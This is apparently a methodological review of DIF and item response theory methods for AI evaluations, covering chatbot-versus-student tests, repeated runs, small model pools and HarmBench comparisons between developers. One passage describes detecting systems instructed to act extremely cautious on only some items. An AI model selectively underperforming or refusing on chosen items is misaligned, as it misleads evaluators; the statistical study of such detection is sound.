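This effect-size condition is far stricter than the p-value threshold. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, so it must reach $2\times0.035\times|\ell_0|$ to meet the condition. With 1,000 test-takers and a question that half of them pass, $|\ell_0|$ is 693 and the statistic must be about 49, whereas 3.8 is enough for one coefficient to be significant at the 5% level. The condition is more lenient for easy questions. If 95% pass, $|\ell_0|$ drops to 199 and a statistic of 14 is enough.

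Neither screen corrected for the number of questions.

### Flags and false flags

The researchers built 50 negative controls for each test to find out how many flags would appear by chance. In each control, 60 randomly chosen students took the place of the chatbots, so both groups came from the same population and every flag was false. The table adds up the counts that Zeinfeld and colleagues list for each question.

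| Test and screen | Questions flagged with real chatbots | False flags in 50 controls | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Mantel-Haenszel | 17 of 22 | 28 of 1,100 | 2.5% |
| Chemistry, logistic | 10 of 22 | 31 to 40 of 1,100 | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Entrance exam, Mantel-Haenszel | 29 of 40 | 67 of 2,000 | 3.4% |
| Entrance exam, logistic | 10 of 40 | 0 of 2,000 | 0% |

The Mantel-Haenszel screen's overall false-flag rate was below 5% on both tests, and on the chemistry test it produced slightly fewer false flags than the logistic screen. The researchers nevertheless concluded that it was noisy, citing questions it had flagged in 8% to 10% of the controls, and chose the logistic screen as their main method. Even if every exam question had a true false-flag rate of exactly 5%, about four of the 40 would collect five or more false flags in 50 controls by chance, and only two did.

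Most of the logistic screen's false flags came from chemistry questions 5, 9 and 10, which it flagged in 16% to 22% of the controls. Their item-total correlations (the correlation between passing a question and the rest score) were 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04, below the customary minimum of 0.20. Questions above 0.20 were stable. The researchers ultimately recommend using the logistic screen only on questions that reach 0.20, which removes question 5 from the list of flagged chemistry questions. However, they adopted this rule after seeing which questions had caused trouble, and they did not try it on a third test.

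The difficulty of the questions may also matter. All but one of the logistic screen's false flags in chemistry fell on questions 5 to 10, the six that more than 90% of students passed. Easy questions tend to have low item-total correlations because so few people fail them, and the effect-size condition is lenient for them. Easiness probably doesn't account for rates as high as 22%, but it is a concern for safety evaluations, where most systems pass many of the items, because requiring a minimum item-total correlation could exclude a large part of the evaluation.

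Question 20 is missing from both lists of flagged questions, although every chatbot run passed it and only 55% of students did. Question 9, the only other question that every run passed, is also missing from both lists. Perhaps the analysis dropped these questions because an odds ratio has no finite value when one group never fails. If so, the procedure missed one of the test's largest gaps between chatbots and students.

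### Two lists with opposite directions

Both screens also report which group a question favours. The table shows the ten chemistry questions that both screens flagged.

| Question | Students passing | Chatbot runs passing | Mantel-Haenszel list favours | Logistic list favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.921 | 0.802 | Chatbots | Students |
| 6 | 0.918 | 0.479 | Chatbots | Students |
| 7 | 0.968 | 0.667 | Chatbots | Students |
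| 12 | 0.563 | 0.865 | Students | Chatbots |
| 14 | 0.827 | 0.458 | Chatbots | Students |
| 15 | 0.783 | 0.365 | Chatbots | Students |
| 16 | 0.429 | 0.917 | Students | Chatbots |
| 17 | 0.484 | 0.979 | Students | Chatbots |
| 19 | 0.374 | 0.802 | Students | Chatbots |
| 22 | 0.658 | 0.240 | Chatbots | Students |

The two lists give opposite directions on every row, and the Mantel-Haenszel direction is always opposite to the raw pass rates. The same is true of the Mantel-Haenszel direction and the raw rates for the other seven chemistry questions that only the Mantel-Haenszel screen flagged. On the entrance exam, the two screens flagged ten questions in common, all in opposite directions.

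Zeinfeld and colleagues present DIF analysis's conflict with the raw rates as a strength. They cite questions 6 and 7, where chatbots have an advantage after controlling for ability even though students scored higher on average. They treat the disagreement between the screens as a reason to run the negative controls and give question 1 as an example, but question 1 is not in their list of logistic flags.

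Matching on ability can reverse a raw gap, but it is very unlikely to have done so here. On the 21 questions other than question 6, the chatbot runs averaged 16.3 correct answers and the students 14.8. Because the chatbots' matching score was slightly higher, adjusting for it should make their poor result on question 6 look worse. The case is even clearer for question 17, which the chatbots passed in 94 of 96 runs. For that question to favour students, students of similar ability would have to pass it more than 98% of the time, but only 48% of all students passed it.

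A simpler explanation is that the directions in the Mantel-Haenszel list are reversed, for instance because the software took the chatbots and students in the opposite order from what the researchers expected. Swapping the groups turns an odds ratio of 3 into 1/3 but doesn't change its size on the log scale or its p-value, so the number of flags would stay the same. With the directions corrected, the two screens would agree on the direction of all 20 questions they both flagged, and the published examples of a reversed gap would disappear.

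The Mantel-Haenszel flags split almost evenly between the two directions, regardless of which label belongs to which direction, with eight against nine in chemistry and fifteen against fourteen on the exam. Such a balance is more likely when unfair questions contaminate the matching score. The researchers did not remove flagged questions from that score, and the usual assumption that most questions are fair is hard to defend when a screen flags three quarters of the test.

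### What the experts found

Two chemistry experts reviewed the questions on the logistic list, where the directions agree with the raw rates. They worked separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. On the questions that favoured chatbots, they noted that the chatbots avoided a common misconception about sodium chloride (question 12), kept track of a solution through several manipulations (16), applied the conservation of matter to a whole experiment (17) and assigned oxidation states correctly (19).

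Questions 6, 7, 14 and 15 favoured students. Questions 6 and 7 involved matching symbols to incomplete diagrams of particles, while 14 and 15 depended on wording and long calculations. For example, question 15 includes the detail that two gas volumes were measured under the same conditions, and a student has to realise that the volumes can therefore be used in place of amounts of gas.

Some of these explanations may reflect hindsight. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they read it, and they did not review any unflagged questions for comparison, as Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge. They attributed the chatbots' failure on question 14 partly to its many steps, yet question 16 also has several steps and favoured the chatbots. Errors in question 14 can carry over into question 15, so the two flags may have a single cause. Question 22 had a gap of 42 percentage points,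 but the published review does not discuss it. A better test would mix flagged and unflagged questions, hide the results, and ask the experts to predict which group each question favours.

### What twenty runs are worth

Both screens treat the chatbot runs as independent test-takers. But if GPT-4o misreads a diagram once, it will probably misread it in most other runs. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, since patients at one clinic resemble each other. *Cluster-randomized controlled trials* (Chaplin and Dwan, 2023) calls ignoring this resemblance a unit-of-analysis error, one that makes p-values too small and confidence intervals too narrow.

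The standard correction gives an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number of runs per system, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same system on the same item. The effective sample size would be 120 if the runs were unrelated ($\rho = 0$) and 6 if each system always gave the same answer to the same item ($\rho = 1$).

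Zeinfeld and colleagues do not report this correlation, so any value is an assumption. A value of 0.9 describes systems that are nearly consistent from run to run. For example, if half of the systems passed an item 97% of the time and the other half 3%, the correlation would be 0.88. With $\rho=0.9$, the denominator is $1+19\times0.9=18.1$, and the 120 runs are equivalent to about 6.6 independent runs. The 96 runs in the chemistry data, at 16 per system, are also equivalent to about 6.6.

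Measurements from other tasks suggest that 0.9 is plausible but towards the high end. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated attempts at the same coding problems, depending on the model. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace where models trade over many steps, final net worth had a correlation of 0.626 between two runs of the same model. Chance can affect long tasks like this more than it affects a multiple-choice question. The table shows the effective sample size for six systems at both values.

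| Runs per system | Total runs | Effective size, $\rho=0.9$ | Effective size, $\rho=0.626$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 120 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 6.7 | 9.6 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of systems divided by the correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, running a seventh system once would add more information about the group than a thousand extra runs of the existing six.

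Repeated runs are still useful for measuring each system. If a system complies with a harmful request one time in ten, a single run would miss this 90% of the time, but twenty runs would all miss it only 12% of the time. Twenty runs also estimate a system's pass rate on an item with a standard error of at most 11 percentage points, while a single run shows only a pass or a fail.

The right unit for counting sample size depends on the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test in which Anthropic gave Claude 2 a set of 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. For a claim about how often prompts succeed against Claude 2, the sample size is 328 prompts, not 1,640 responses. The sample size is the number of chatbots if the claim is about how chatbots differ from students.

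The result for question 6 depends heavily on whether the analyst counts systems or runs. Its 46 passes in 96 runs could come from three systems that nearly always passed and three that nearly always failed, but readers cannot check because the published rates combine all six systems. With that split, three of six systems failed, compared with 8% of students. At least three of six randomly chosen students would fail 0.9% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence for one question examined alone, but it would not be significant after a correction for 22 questions, which lowers the threshold to 0.23%. An analyst who counted the 96 runs as independent would put the probability at practically zero.

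The six systems also differ from one another. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024), by two of the same researchers, reported that chatbots have different reasoning profiles. In the newer study, the older models cluster at lower scores and the newer ones at higher scores. A Mantel-Haenszel band may therefore contain only two or three systems, and the interaction term in the logistic screen largely compares three older models with three newer ones. Seven of the ten logistic flags on the exam, and three of the ten in chemistry, were for non-uniform DIF.

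### Why the negative controls miss the problem

The control groups consisted of 60 different students, whose answers were practically independent. The controls therefore estimate the false-flag rate for independent test-takers, but the chatbot runs are not independent. A more realistic control would pick six students at random, enter each answer sheet sixteen times with a few random changes, and run the screens on those 96 sheets.

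Suppose, as a simple case, that the sheets are exact copies, half of all students pass the question, and ability plays no role. If three of the six chosen students passed, the copied group would match the other students, and the Mantel-Haenszel screen would not flag the question. If four passed, the odds ratio would be 2 with a p-value of about 0.002, and the screen would flag it. The chance of any split other than three against three is 44 in 64, or 69%. With the real chatbots, the screen flagged 77% of the chemistry questions and 73% of the exam questions. Copying alone could therefore produce the large number of flags, even if every question were fair.

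Copying causes far fewer false flags in the logistic screen. With 96 copied sheets and 931 students, the screen would flag the same question only if all six students passed or all six failed, which happens 3% of the time. It would flag a question that 92% of students pass if at least two of the six failed, which happens 8% of the time. Its strict effect-size condition prevents the other false flags, since its p-values are just as misleading as those of the Mantel-Haenszel test. Ten flags out of 22, or out of 40, are more than copying would usually produce, so the logistic results probably reflect some real differences between these six chatbots and the students.

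*Multilevel Generalized Mantel-Haenszel for Differential Item Functioning Detection* (2019) simulated DIF tests on pupils clustered in schools. The ordinary test's false-flag rate stayed at 5% when each school contained members of both groups being compared, such as girls and boys. When everyone in a school belonged to the same group, as when schools are compared by teaching method, the rate exceeded 5% and rose with the correlation within schools and the number of pupils per school. Chatbot runs resemble the second situation because all the runs of a system belong to the same group, and adding runs raises the false-flag rate further.

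Sharafi, Mousavi and colleagues (2017), in *Assessment of Differential Item Functioning in Health-Related Outcomes*, found almost no such effect. In their simulations, ordinary logistic regression controlled false flags about as well as a version that modelled the clusters. Members of a simulated cluster had similar abilities, and matching on the total score can largely remove that similarity. But repeated runs of a system also tend to give the same answer to the same question for reasons that the total score does not capture. Both studies used at least 50 clusters and correlations of 0.45 or less, compared with six clusters and a correlation of 0.9 here.

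An analyst can build the clustering into the statistical model. In *Examining Differential Item Functioning (DIF) in Self-Reported Health Survey Data*, Chen Kaptur, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a logistic regression with random effects, in which each cluster departs from its group by an amount drawn from a bell curve. The analyst judges the difference between groups against the spread of those departures. But six systems give only a rough estimate of that spread. Even if the departures could be observed directly, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that tests at the 5% level have actual error rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 models, even when the analyst treats models as clusters.

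### One system per developer

The comparison between chatbots and students at least has several systems on one side and hundreds of people on the other. A safety evaluator who compares two developers may have one system from each. The observed difference in pass rates on an item is then

$$d=(D_A-D_B)+(q_A-q_B)+e$$

where $D$ is the typical effect of a developer's methods, $q$ is the quirk of the particular system, and $e$ is the noise from running each system a limited number of times. More runs shrink $e$ towards zero, but they leave the sum of the other two differences untouched. A developer difference of 30 percentage points with no quirks gives the same data as no developer difference and quirks that differ by 30 points.

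Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticised a medical trial for having only one hospital in each condition. The trial recruited 41 older adults with depression at each of two hospitals, one offering an additional treatment and the other only the usual care. Any difference between the two groups of patients could come from the treatment or from the hospital. With two hospitals and two group averages to estimate, no degrees of freedom remain for measuring how much hospitals vary by themselves, and recruiting more patients at each hospital would not add any.

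Suppose developer A's system refuses a question about laboratory safety in all 20 runs and developer B's system answers it in all 20. A Mantel-Haenszel test on the 40 runs would give an extremely small p-value. Developer A may have a stricter policy on chemistry, or this version of its model may react to one word in the prompt that the next version might ignore. The evaluator can report that these two systems treat the item differently, which is useful to someone choosing between them, but has no basis for attributing the difference to the developers.

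The chatbot study included two systems per developer, which is enough to see whether a pattern recurs but too few for a statistical test. With two systems against two, even a perfect split has a p-value of 2/6, or 0.33. Including more systems from each developer would help estimate how much its models vary, although related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

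## Whether an ability scale can be estimated from few models

A DIF test matches systems on ability scores, which can come from an IRT model. The model has to estimate the items' difficulties and discriminations from the same response matrix as the abilities. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains that estimation is straightforward when either the abilities or the item parameters are known, and harder when both are unknown. AI evaluators usually know neither and have far more items than systems.

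### Many answers per system, few per item

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-parameter models to six safety benchmarks. The HarmBench data covered 77 systems and 400 items, while the data for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, covered 29 systems and 11,435 items. The SafetyBench model therefore estimated each system's ability from thousands of answers, but each item's difficulty and discrimination from only 29. Setting ten systems aside to check the results left 19 answers per item.

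A best case shows how little so few answers reveal. Suppose that the analyst already knows every system's ability, that the item has a discrimination of 1, and that all $n$ systems have the same chance $p$ of passing it. The standard error of the item's difficulty is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

The table applies this formula to an item that systems pass half the time and to one that they pass 95% of the time.

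| Systems | Standard error at 50% (logits) | Standard error at 95% (logits) | Chance that every system passes the 95% item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 1.32 | 54% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 23% |
| 77 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 2% |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.33 | below 0.01% |

If every system passes an item, the data show only that the item is easy for these systems. Its difficulty could be slightly below their abilities or far below them, and its maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity. If each of a dozen systems has a 95% chance of passing an item, all of them will pass it more often than not.

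Abilities are much easier to estimate. For 400 items of medium difficulty, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.1 logits for a system's ability. The order of the systems also depends very little on the item parameters. Spagliardi and colleagues' ability estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with plain pass rates on all six benchmarks. An evaluator therefore loses little by sorting a dozen systems into bands by rest score.

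### Four estimators, tested on simulated benchmarks

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether the usual software copes with matrices of this shape. They took item parameters and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated responses under three common IRT models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could measure how far each estimate missed. They ran 18,000 simulation conditions and compared four estimators that recent benchmark studies have used:

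- *Marginal maximum likelihood* assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a bell curve. It looks for the item parameters that make the observed answers most likely, averaged over that curve.
- *Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is.
- *Variational inference* speeds this up by fitting a simple distribution that approximates the one the draws would come from.
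- The *neural pseudo-Siamese estimator* trains a pair of neural networks side by side, one for the systems and one for the items.

No estimator worked well in every setting. The classical ones could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and those that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few systems or their abilities were not normally distributed. Computational limits have influenced the choice of method for years. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), which fitted IRT models to the answers of neural networks, used variational inference because marginal maximum likelihood would not work on its larger datasets.

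Real errors may be larger than the simulated ones because Jiang, Kwon and colleagues generated their data from IRT models, which normally leave out the mistakes that related systems share.

### Skewed and clustered abilities

The shape of the ability distribution matters because an item's difficulty can be located only where there are systems. Suppose six systems form two clusters, three near −2 logits and three near +2, and only the upper cluster passes an item. The item's difficulty could be almost anywhere in the gap. Under a bell curve, most systems would lie in that gap, so an estimator that assumes one depends heavily on an assumption that is wrong here.

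Ability in real pools of systems does depart from the bell curve. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results for AI agents on many benchmarks, reports a skewness of −0.98 for ability, which means a long tail of weak systems. Strong systems often bunch together. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites poor separation among the top models as a reason to doubt that benchmarks reflect the models' real capabilities.

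This problem can be extreme in safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of the 77 systems that Spagliardi and colleagues examined scored above 95%. Their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and the researchers count this finer separation as a strength of IRT. But the scale stretches very small differences at the top. A score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe answers, and a score of 99.9% means one. On the log-odds scale, one more unsafe answer would lower the system at 99.9% by 0.69 logits, but the system at 95.7% by only 0.02. One changed answer could move a very safe system into a different ability band.

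### Estimates that run to infinity

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that if all the systems above some ability pass an item and all those below it fail, the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit, because the fit keeps improving as the curve approaches a vertical step.

In a small pool, an item can easily look discriminating by luck. If exactly one of twelve systems fails an item that has nothing to do with safety, there is a one in twelve chance that the failing system is the weakest, which would make the item look perfectly discriminating. Among 400 such items, about 33 would look that way, compared with about five in a pool of 77 systems. Spagliardi and colleagues dropped items with a response variance of 0.01 or less before selecting items for shorter tests, but a single failure among 77 systems gives a variance of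 0.013, so items that only one system fails would pass the filter.

Discrimination estimates can also be exactly zero, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found for 39 of the 135 anatomy questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The chance of passing such an item is the same at every ability, so its difficulty is undefined. Some of these questions may be faulty and others merely uninformative for the systems in the pool, and a zero estimate alone is not enough to tell which.

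Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable discrimination estimates are in a pool of up to 192 systems, which is very large for a safety study. They split the systems at random into halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept on average only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Some loss is inevitable, because the highest estimates tend to be partly inflated by chance. But the loss was about two thirds even with as many as 96 systems in each half, so discriminations estimated from a dozen systems are unlikely to be reliable.

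Adding priors, which shrink extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%. The researchers recommend using them as standard practice for pools of this size. Some of the improvement occurs because both halves use the same priors, which pull their estimates towards the same values.

### Is a dozen systems enough?

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that 12 systems were enough for stable difficulty estimates. The researchers ranked the available systems by overall capability and divided the ranking into roughly equal intervals so that their selection covered a wide range. This avoids the clustering problem and is a good approach for anyone who can choose which systems to test.

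The claim concerns difficulty, which takes less data to estimate than discrimination. The study uses its estimates to describe how difficulty is distributed across a benchmark, where errors in single items partly cancel out. A DIF test, however, needs an accurate estimate of one item's difficulty in each of two groups. With 12 systems, the best-case standard error of an item's difficulty is 0.58 logits. If they are split into two groups of six, the standard error of the difference between the groups is at best 1.15 logits, twice as large. The study's diagnostics also include standard convergence checks, but a calculation can converge on a very uncertain estimate.

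*Messier* uses a stricter minimum and fits a separate IRT model to a group of benchmarks only if at least 20 systems remain. Its models are one-parameter models, which leave out discrimination, so 20 systems may not be enough for a two-parameter model. Many agent benchmarks would fail even this requirement. Requiring results for at least five systems left the researchers with 28 benchmarks, requiring ten left 14, and requiring 15 left nine.

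### How errors in ability become false or missed flags

Random errors in ability can produce false flags when one group is safer than the other. Suppose developer A's systems are on average 2 logits safer than developer B's, and the analyst matches them on an ability estimate from the other items. If an A system and a B system have the same estimate, the A system has probably had bad luck and the B system good luck, so the A system is probably still the safer one. The expected difference in true ability is

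$$(1-r)\,D$$

where $D$ is the average gap between the groups and $r$ is the reliability of the estimate, the share of its variance within a group that reflects real differences. With a reliability of 0.9, fair items with a discrimination of 1 appear to favour developer A by about 0.2 logits. With a reliability of 0.5, which is plausible for a very short test or for systems bunched near the ceiling, they appear to favour A by a full logit.

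This error is more likely to produce false flags in a larger comparison, as with a contaminated matching score. The test would usually miss even the one-logit error with six systems on each side, but with 96 the standard error is about 0.29 and the test would flag many fair items.

An error in one system's estimated ability also affects every item. If the analyst underestimates the ability of one of a developer's three systems by 0.9 logits, that developer will look about 0.3 logits too good, on average, on every item with a discrimination of 1. Weak signals in the same direction on several items may therefore all come from one such error.

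Wrong discrimination estimates can hide a faulty item or make a sound one look faulty. Suppose that all of developer A's systems are safer overall than all of developer B's, and that every A system passes an item and every B system fails it. The item may favour A's systems, or it may discriminate sharply at an ability level between the two groups. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. A two-parameter model can account for the pattern with a very steep curve, in which case the analyst will miss any DIF.

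An evaluator who applies that steep curve to new systems makes the opposite error. If an item's true discrimination is 1 but the estimate from the first pool was 3.6, an error as large as those for AdvBench's top items without priors, the model predicts an 86% pass rate for systems half a logit above the item's difficulty and 14% for systems half a logit below. The true rates are 62% and 38%. If one developer's new systems are mostly above the item's difficulty and another's are mostly below, the item will seem to favour the developer with the weaker systems.

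### What a pool of 192 systems made possible

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled a pool covering eight benchmarks and 5,067 usable items, with one response from each system to each item. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, and the data were clearly inconsistent with the assumption that all items discriminate equally. For the 134 systems with a valid score on every item, they then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities.

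Three factors explained 77% of the variance, compared with 69% for two and 47% for one. The researchers named them *refusal strictness*, *truthfulness* and *contextual harm*. Ability on HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a system for answering harmless requests that look dangerous.

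This affects matching. Suppose a suite has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and two systems each score 150. One refuses 90 of the harmful requests and answers 60 of the harmless ones, while the other refuses 60 and answers 90. If each system is typical of its developer, a DIF test that matches on the total score will find that the harmful requests generally favour the first developer and the harmless ones the second. The resulting flags would reflect a difference in policy and wouldn't help identify faulty items. An evaluator can avoid them by matching systems on their scores within each kind of request.

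It is more certain that there is more than one factor than how many there are. A standard procedure for choosing the number compares the factors with those found in random data. One version of this procedure kept three factors, and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly decide between the two.

The grouping also follows how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged the responses for all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. The two in the contextual-harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones scored by searching the response for set phrases. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, scored with an automatic text-comparison measure, and Do-Not-Answer, scored with a classifier. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, so their separation from HarmBench is surprising if the factors reflect only the items' content.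 Scoring all the responses with one judge would help show how much of the pattern comes from the graders.

The factor analysis needs a large pool of systems because it depends on correlations across them. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, for instance, correlate at 0.58. With 134 independent systems, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.68. With 12, it would run from 0.01 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing or have almost nothing in common.

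Choosing the most discriminating items also needs a large pool, and the gain over random items is sometimes small. The researchers built a 25-item test for each factor and checked how well it predicted full scores for held-out systems. The typical error for refusal strictness was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items, and for contextual harm it was 0.065, compared with 0.067.

Other results can help someone with a single system, once a larger study has published its item parameters. A *person-fit* statistic measures how unlikely a system's pattern of passes and fails is given its ability, for example because it fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed systems to be extremely cautious on only some of the items, and the statistic flagged at least 80% of these runs under each version of the instruction. They still needed the large pool to set the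 alarm threshold, which was the tenth percentile of 171 systems. In a pool of ten, the threshold would depend on the one or two most unusual systems.

Their simplest check doesn't need an ability scale. It compares a system's answers to 500 items with stored answers from known systems, and it correctly identified 13 of 14 systems.

### Pools of related systems

The count of 192 systems overstates the independent evidence. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 36 of them, including many sizes and versions of the same generation. When the researchers collected new answers from 16 services in their catalogue, two appeared to be running the same model. Systems in one random half probably had close relatives in the other, so even the improved figures of 68% and 76% may overstate how well the discriminations would hold for a new developer's systems. Putting all of a developer's systems into the same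 half would be a harder test.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave 25 systems a 240-item questionnaire about their own behaviour and found five factors. Because systems of different sizes in one family are not independent, the researchers repeated the factor analysis, leaving out one family at a time. The verbosity factor depended most on a single family, OpenAI's, and the researchers do not claim that the five factors would hold for a different pool.

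The same check would suit an ability scale meant for DIF analysis. The evaluator would refit the scale without each developer's systems in turn and see whether the remaining systems kept their positions and the items kept their estimated difficulties. A large shift would mean that one developer's systems largely determine the scale used to match the others. With only two developers, each refit would use only one developer's systems, and DIF could cause a shift as easily as an unstable scale could.

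## HarmBench: OpenAI models against Anthropic models

Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF in HarmBench with 21 systems from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. When they matched systems on overall HarmBench ability, they flagged 13 items that the two developers' systems passed at different rates. When they matched on narrower scores, only one flag remained. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that most of the flags arose because HarmBench mixes several behaviours. Readers can use their published counts to compare this explanation with others.

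### Two judges and a strict pass mark

The responses come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Stewart and colleagues used version 1.17.0 and kept the 81 of 87 listed systems that had complete results. They wanted a dataset that might measure one thing, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Of the four candidates in HELM Safety, they chose HarmBench, where the average pass rate is 67%, because the other three have average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which leaves little to analyse.

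HarmBench has 199 *standard* items that make a harmful request directly, 99 *contextual* items that place the request inside a longer scenario, and 100 *copyright* items that ask the system to reproduce protected text. The scoring rule excluded two of the original 400 items. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page on the same response matrix, notes that the original evaluation applied 16 attack methods to the requests and graded the responses with its own classifier. HELM sends each request without an attack, so its results concern ordinary refusals, not resistance to attack.

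OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each grade every response on a five-point scale. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) chose these two models for *HELM Safety* partly because other candidates refused to grade harmful text. In a trial on one permissive system's responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73%, while GPT-4o graded all of them.

HELM averages the two judges' grades into a score between 0 and 1. Stewart and colleagues count a response as a pass only if the score is exactly 1, which requires top marks from both judges. A system that declines a request but adds background that one judge considers slightly risky therefore fails the item, just like a system that complied in full. Stewart and colleagues call the rule conservative and acknowledge that a different threshold might show gradations that this one hides.

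Even under this rule, both developers' systems pass most items. The average pass rate is 86.6% for OpenAI and 88.9% for Anthropic, so about three of the 21 OpenAI systems and one of the 11 Anthropic systems fail a typical item. A typical item therefore provides little information about how the two developers differ.

### Matching in three bands and a simulated cutoff

Stewart and colleagues used Mantel-Haenszel as the main test, with the systems sorted into three bands by estimated ability. As a check, they fitted a logistic regression with ability and developer as predictors and no interaction. They kept its estimates finite with a *ridge* penalty, which grows with the square of each coefficient.

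They fixed the groups in advance and required at least eight systems from each developer. They describe that minimum as a practical choice, not a validated sample size. They also compared the 48 closed systems with the 33 open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

With groups this small, the usual formulas for p-values are unreliable. Stewart and colleagues obtained their cutoffs by simulation instead:

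1. Fit an IRT model to the real responses. It gives every system a probability of passing every item and ignores who built the system, so it contains no DIF.
2. Draw a random pass or fail for each system on each item from these probabilities, and leave the developer labels as they are.
3. Run the DIF test on this invented matrix. Record the size of each item's log odds ratio, and the largest size among all the items.
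4. Repeat the process 5,000 times.

An item's own cutoff is the value its log odds ratio exceeds in 5% of the invented matrices. The *family-wise cutoff* is the value that the largest log odds ratio in a matrix exceeds in 5% of them. If the simulation is realistic, the family-wise cutoff gives only a 5% chance of any false flags among 398 fair items, so 13 flags would be very strong evidence of DIF. The method accounts for the group sizes, the skewed pass rates and the number of items without a large-sample approximation, but it assumes that the invented matrices vary as much as real responses to fair items would.

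The choice of statistic affects which items can be flagged. Log odds ratios are much noisier on easy items than on items of medium difficulty. When 21 systems are compared with 11 and the bands are ignored, the standard error is about 0.74 logits for an item that half the systems pass and about 1.7 for one that 95% pass. The largest value in a simulated matrix therefore tends to come from an easy item, and every other item has to exceed a cutoff set by that noise. Dividing each log odds ratio by its standard error before taking the largest would treat the items more equally. The ridge penalty partly does the same, because it shrinks the noisiest estimates most, which may be why the logistic check flagged slightly more items.

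An ordinary permutation test gives a rough idea of how large a difference must be to reach significance. If we ignore ability and divide the 5% threshold by 398, an item needs seven failures from Anthropic's systems and none from OpenAI's, or 15 from OpenAI's and none from Anthropic's. Few items have that many failures, so the study could detect only large differences, and only on a minority of items.

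### How badly one ability fits

Matching on overall ability makes sense only if one ability accounts for the responses. Stewart and colleagues tested this by hiding 20% of the responses, fitting several IRT models to the rest, and predicting the hidden ones. They repeated this with five random selections of hidden responses.

*Log-loss* measures how good the predictions are, and lower is better. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual result. The last column of the table converts the log-loss back into a typical probability.

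| Model | Fitted quantities | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 67% chance of passing, for every response | 1 | 0.63 | 53% |
| One ability, two-parameter | 877 | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, Rasch | 479 | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, three-parameter | 1,275 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, Rasch | 641 | 0.263 | 77% |
| Three abilities, two-parameter | 1,039 | 0.258 | 77% |
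| Seven abilities, two-parameter | 1,363 | 0.255 | 77% |

The three abilities correspond to standard, contextual and copyright items, and the seven abilities correspond to HarmBench's subject categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. The three-parameter model also gives each item a minimum pass rate, which even the least safe systems reach.

The log-loss falls from 0.470 with one ability to 0.258 with three, but the figure of 0.470 almost certainly reflects a failed fit. The Rasch model is the special case of the two-parameter model in which all items discriminate equally, so the best two-parameter fit can't be worse than the best Rasch fit on the data used for fitting. Yet the information criteria that Stewart and colleagues report imply a much lower log-likelihood on those data for the two-parameter model (about −12,000) than for the Rasch model (about −8,100).

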